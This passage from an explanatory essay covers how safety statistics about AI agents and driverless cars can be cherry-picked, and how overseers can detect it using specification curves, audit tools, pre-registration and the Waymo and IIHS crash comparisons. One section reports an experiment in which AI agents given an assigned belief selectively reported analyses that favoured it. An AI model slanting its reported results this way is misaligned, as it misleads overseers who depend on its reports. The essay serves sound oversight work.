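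The two sides could dispute the list of 40 itself. The company could argue that unsafe actions without damage don't matter, which leaves 4 falls in 20 breakdowns, and that stopped runs are incomplete data, which leaves 4 in 10. The overseer could reply that excluding stopped runs makes the sample depend on the outcome. Removing the breakdowns that do this from the original 40 leaves 0 falls in 20. Either side could also pad the list with near-copies, for example by dividing long runs from short ones at 30, 31 and 32 minutes.

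### Specification curves

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, turned this kind of search into a standard method. The analyst lists the reasonable options for each choice in the analysis, runs every valid combination (called a specification) on the data set, and sorts the results by size. A plot shows the results in the upper half and the choices behind each one in the lower half, so readers can see which choices affect the results.

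A reasonable specification must fit the theory it tests, be statistically valid and not duplicate another. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that competent researchers will list different reasonable specifications. If two researchers have similar lists but publish opposite results, they probably picked different specifications from those lists. If their lists barely overlap, they disagree about method.

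The main example in "Specification Curve Analysis" is a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take those storms less seriously. Five choices, such as which storms to leave out and how to measure femininity, combined to give 1,728 ways to run the analysis. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were in the predicted direction, but only 37 of those were statistically significant. That is 2 percent of all the analyses, and on average 5 percent would be significant if names had no effect.

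The analyst can also test a curve formally by shuffling the names among the storms, recomputing all 1,728 results, and repeating this many times to see how often chance produces a curve as strong as the real one. *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being* (2022) criticises formal tests of the median result but keeps the plot as a way to explore how much the choices matter. The median is a particular problem for safety data, because a large rise under one definition of harm and a large fall under another could produce a median near zero.

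The scaffolding study by Gringras shows that even a long list of specifications can leave out most of the possible ones. In that study, one scaffold lowered safety scores under all 18 specifications in the main curve, which varies three of the 29 choices that the study's plan lists as open to the researcher. A broader exploratory curve varies nine choices, which gives 384 specifications. Varying all 29, with only two options for each, would give more than 500 million.

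Plots of many specifications are also hard to read. *IPMAN* (2026), which proposes a way to prune such plots, argues that readers can barely match results to choices with 144 specifications and have almost no chance with 1,728. Simonsohn and colleagues plotted only 300 of theirs: the 50 highest, the 50 lowest and 200 chosen at random. An overseer should therefore ask for the results as a data file as well as a plot.

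More simply, the curve can show where the main result falls. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) gives 200 estimates, of which 198 are negative. The estimate it had declared as its main one, −0.474, is slightly closer to zero than the median of −0.533, so the researchers don't appear to have picked a flattering one. They don't count significant results as evidence because the specifications depend heavily on one another. For the same reason, 36 breakdowns showing a rise are not 36 independent findings.

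### AI agents that draw up the list

A list written by one analyst reflects that analyst's ideas. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) shows how easily AI agents slant an analysis, then uses them to produce a wider list.

Researchers gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 real data on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph assigning it a belief about the answer, and all agents were told to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs reported systematically different results on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposite views. The gap between the agents shrank but didn't vanish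 when the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection to welfare attitudes.

Reviewing the reports one by one would not have exposed this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of the 160 reports. Most of the human reviewers passed 78 percent of a sample of 40 reports, though they often disagreed with one another.

This experiment comes closer to testing AI reporters than the two benchmarks on causal reasoning do, because the agents had raw data and only the stated belief differed. Inability can't explain why the errors followed the belief. But the researchers assigned the belief as a role, which is different from a user asking for good news, and no result had consequences for the model. The experiment therefore gives some support to the compliance explanation but doesn't test self-serving choice.

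The slant arose in two stages. Agents on both sides got nearly identical results in the first of ten rounds, but then tried different kinds of analysis. At the end, they tended to report a result that suited their belief. A complete log of one agent's work would show this selective reporting, but it could miss the earlier slant in the choice of analyses because it would contain only those the agent tried.

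To build their own list, Miao and colleagues therefore used both agents with opposing beliefs and agents with none, logged every model, and discarded those that failed review. This left 4,392 analyses on immigration and cost about $100. They then computed an m-value for each published result by doubling the share of analyses that were at least as extreme as that result in the same direction. In the invented example, 2 of the 40 breakdowns show a fall at least as large as the published one, so the m-value is 2 × 2/40 = 0.10.

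On immigration, 13.5 percent of the human teams' reported results were among the most extreme 5 percent of the agents' analyses. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. They may be right, but about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, so the agents' list may have been too narrow. The m-value, like the count of 4 in 40, depends on that list. Rebuilding the list with a different model, GPT-5.4, led to the same conclusion for 93 percent of the human results. This suggests that the choice of model matters little, but both models may have missed the same methods.

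### Programs that search for misleading comparisons

Three older tools automate parts of the search. *On Detecting Cherry-picked Trendlines* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for scoring claims about change over time. *Bias in OLAP Queries* (Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu, 2018) presents the program HypDB, which checks comparisons between groups in a database. *Can you Trust the Trend?* (Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman, 2018) presents a method that searches a whole data set for trends that change when an analyst splits the data.

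| Tool | Input | Procedure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support score | Data, a claimed trend, and the allowed start and end points | Check the claim for every allowed pair of points | Share of pairs that fit the claim |
| HypDB | A table of cases and a comparison of two groups' averages | Find variables whose mix differs between the groups, then repeat the comparison with a fixed mix | A warning, a ranked list of explanations and an adjusted comparison |
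| Simpson search | A table with an outcome and many other variables | For each pair of variables, compare the overall trend in one with the trends within groups formed by the other | Pairs for which the trend vanishes or reverses |

Suppose an agent's monthly rates of unsafe actions from January to June are 3.0, 4.2, 3.1, 3.6, 3.9 and 3.4 percent, and the company compares February with June and reports a fall. There are nine ways to compare a month in the first quarter with one in the second. Only the three that start in February show a fall, so the claim's support score is 33 percent. *MithraDetective* (Nagafuchi, Lin and colleagues, 2020) presents a public tool built on this method. The tool gives a support of 0.001 to the claim that Detroit's summers are colder than its winters.

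The score depends on which start and end points an expert allows. It doesn't measure intent, and Asudeh and colleagues say that a poorly supported trend misleads people even if nobody chose it to mislead. The original method varies the dates but not the categories. A later paper, *On Detecting Cherry-picked Generalizations*, extends the idea to claims that pool groups too broadly, and lists large subgroups that contradict them.

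In HypDB's main example, American Airlines had fewer delays than United across four airports combined, but more at each airport. American did better overall because more of its flights left from airports where delays are rare. HypDB ranked the airport as the main explanation for the reversal, followed by the year. After adjustment, United had slightly fewer delays.

HypDB chooses which variables to adjust for by inferring causes from correlations, and this inference can fail. The invented agent's table is the same whether a new customer or an update changed the mix of tasks, so no program could determine from those columns alone whether to split by type of task. HypDB would need other variables that distinguish the two cases, or an analyst who knows what happened. HypDB also assumes the data include every variable that matters.

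The Simpson search doesn't start from a claim, so it could find a stratum that a company never thought of publishing. Its main test was on answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Overall, answers that people write later in a session are more likely to be accepted, but among sessions of the same length, later answers are less likely to be accepted. The trend reverses because people who write many answers in one session tend to write better ones.

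The search also produces many false leads. With 20 variables there are 380 ordered pairs to test. The program records each group's trend as up, down or not significant and averages these, so it flags a clear overall rise if one group shows a significant fall and the other nine show no significant trend. Small groups rarely show significant trends, so splitting a modest data set can make a real trend appear to vanish. The flagged pairs need checking, and many won't be reversals in the strict sense.

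*Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) describes a way to check a flag by shuffling the data. An overseer could adapt it to the invented agent by shuffling outcomes among tasks of the same type, across both quarters. This removes any real trend within each type, but the pooled rate still falls from about 5.2 to 2.1 percent. The actual fall was from 5.0 to 2.35 percent, so the change in the mix of tasks is enough to explain it.

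### Audits of overlapping groups

Splitting by one variable at a time can miss a problem in a combination of them. Suppose an agent does 500 tasks for each of four groups of customers:

| | English | Other languages | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large customers | 10 unsafe (2%) | 40 unsafe (8%) | 5% |
| Small customers | 40 unsafe (8%) | 10 unsafe (2%) | 5% |
| Both | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A report by customer size or by language would show no difference, although the rate is four times as high in two of the groups as in the others. Such a report hides the effect rather than reversing it. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, studied the same problem in algorithms that look fair by race and by gender but are unfair to some combinations of the two. They proposed auditing a very large family of overlapping groups, and proved that finding the group treated least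 fairly can be computationally hard even for simple families. In practice, their audit relies on learning algorithms that usually work but aren't guaranteed to.

Such audits also need a lot of data. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,048 groups if each attribute can be yes, no or ignored. If no group really differed, testing all of them at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about 3,000 false alarms on average. A strict correction for that many tests would prevent nearly all of these false alarms, but the auditor would need about four times as many cases to detect a given difference. The smallest groups are the hardest to test, because splitting 10,000 tasks by all ten attributes leaves about ten tasks in each group.

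Kearns and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each difference by its group's size. This weighting suits a regulator who cares about the total number of people harmed, but it could hide a rare combination of conditions in which an agent is extremely dangerous. An overseer worried about catastrophes should name such combinations in advance and collect extra cases of them.

### Choosing before the results arrive

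All of these searches are meant to undo a choice someone made after seeing the data. A company can avoid most of the problem by registering its breakdown with a regulator or a public archive before it sees the data. The registered plan should state the strata, the category boundaries, the exposure, the fixed mix, and which cases to leave out. "We will report by risk level" is too vague, because it lets the company decide later what counts as high-risk. To catch drift among graders, the company should also keep a fixed sample of old cases and have each new set of graders relabel it.

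A company that doesn't know which breakdown is best can register several in advance. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that a traditional plan makes researchers commit to one valid analysis, whereas registering a whole specification curve lets them learn which choices affect the answer. The company could still name one breakdown for its headline result, as long as it publishes the others.

Registration shouldn't prevent later additions. Gringras registered three parts of the scaffolding study and added a fourth, on answer formats, after earlier results suggested it. He fixed its design before collecting the new data but labels it exploratory throughout. A company could also label a new category of incident as exploratory.

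When a company moves a category boundary, it should report figures under both the old and new boundaries for a while. In the invented agent's data, the high-risk rate rises if medium tasks count as routine and falls if they count as high-risk. Publishing both sets of figures for the second quarter alone would show that the levels differ, but readers need both sets for both quarters to see that the trends are opposite.

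An outside overseer with access to individual cases can check whether the company followed its plan. The labels "ordinary" and "complicated", which made the worse of two systems look better, passed every test on the published table. With the transcripts, the overseer could have people relabel all 200 cases without telling them the outcome of each case or which system handled it. The reversal would probably disappear, since it depended on four exceptions.

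### Waymo's benchmarks and the insurers' check

Waymo has done more of this than most companies. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), written by five Waymo employees, gives crash rates for human drivers as benchmarks for driverless cars. It uses public records from 2023 for five urban areas in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas, and separates freeways from other streets. It also splits the rates by severity and by type of crash, such as front-to-rear collisions or crashes with pedestrians.

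Matching the human benchmark by place and road type makes a large difference. Human drivers had 2.4 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix. Within each area, the injury crash rate was 1.7 to 2.8 times as high on streets as on freeways. As with Tesla's figures, a benchmark that pooled streets and freeways would make a driverless car look too safe on freeways and too dangerous on streets.

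The benchmarks also have to measure the same thing as the company's figures. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A company normally counts how often its own vehicles crash, so comparing that figure with human crashes per mile makes the company look worse than it is. Scanlon and colleagues follow the RAVE checklist, guidance by academics, developers and insurers that covers this mismatch. Under the checklist, evaluators should also match driving conditions and severity, analyze the data in several ways, and make the work reproducible.

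Scanlon and colleagues published the freeway benchmarks when no company yet offered a commercial passenger service on freeways, so Waymo couldn't choose benchmarks to suit the results of such a service. They also calculated in advance how much driving a test would need. Showing that a car has 25 percent fewer freeway crashes than human drivers would take 21 to 75 million miles for police-reported crashes, depending on the area, and 8.4 to 21.4 billion miles for fatal ones. A claim about freeway deaths after 100 million miles would be premature unless the effect were enormous.

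This falls short of a registered plan because the paper doesn't commit Waymo to a particular comparison. Five areas and five levels of severity give 25 freeway benchmarks before anyone splits them by type of crash. Some choices also favour driverless cars. For example, Scanlon and colleagues raise the human rate for non-fatal injury crashes by nearly half to account for crashes not reported to the police. The adjustment is reasonable, but the share of unreported crashes may differ from city to city. Because the data are public, critics can repeat the calculation without the adjustment.

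In a partly independent check in July 2026, IIHS, the insurers' institute, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities. It counted only crashes that a person would probably report to the police. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
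| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |
| All four | 68% lower |

The results in three of the four cities point in the same direction as the total, so this isn't a reversal, and IIHS notes that the Austin sample was relatively small. But the size of the advantage varies so much that a company could choose Phoenix for an advertisement and a critic could choose Austin. Publishing the results for all four cities makes this kind of selective reporting easy to spot.

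The overall result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, and implies a human rate of about 4.0 per million. Given chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 59 to 75 percent. IIHS counted only driverless crashes against driverless miles. It left out another 25 Waymo crashes that happened while a person supervised the car. Dividing all 89 crashes by the driverless miles would have cut the reduction to about 56 percent.

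IIHS had to judge from each report whether a person would have called the police. For example, it counted every crash with an airbag deployment, but not a crash in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Another team might draw this boundary differently, but to erase Waymo's advantage it would have to count about 200 driverless crashes as reportable instead of 64. IIHS also didn't say in its announcement whether the human rate covers all roads or only streets, which is a bigger uncertainty. If it covers all roads, the 68 percent probably understates Waymo's advantage, because driverless cars drove mostly on streets in those years.

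The check also depends on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash reports. The true mileage would have to be about a third of the stated figure to change the conclusion.

### New harms and confidential data

Fixing the categories in advance only needs to restrict claims about trends. A company can still report a new harm the day it finds one, which addresses the main objection to fixed categories, that they miss harms nobody expected, such as agents attacking outsiders during a test. The old categories should stay in the report so that readers can see whether the total changed or cases only moved between categories. However, old categories accumulate, and someone has to keep applying them. After two or three periods of reporting both versions, the company could drop the old one if an outsider confirms that the new one gives a similar picture of the past.

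Confidentiality is a stronger objection, because transcripts can contain customers' data, trade secrets or instructions for causing harm, and a table with very small groups can identify a customer even without names. But many checks need much less than the full transcripts. Crash counts and odometer readings for each car were enough to show that the Autosteer claim relied on data with missing miles, and RefusalBench released its code and data but withheld the text of its most dangerous prompts.

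For the invented agent, the overseer could write the program that computes all 40 breakdowns, and the company could run it on its own servers and share only the 40 results. The company could still alter the data first, so an inspector bound by a confidentiality agreement should compare a random sample of the records with the original logs. If 5 percent of the records were wrong, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99 percent of the time. The inspector would also need to look for runs that the company had deleted entirely, for example by comparing the number of logged runs with the company's billing records.
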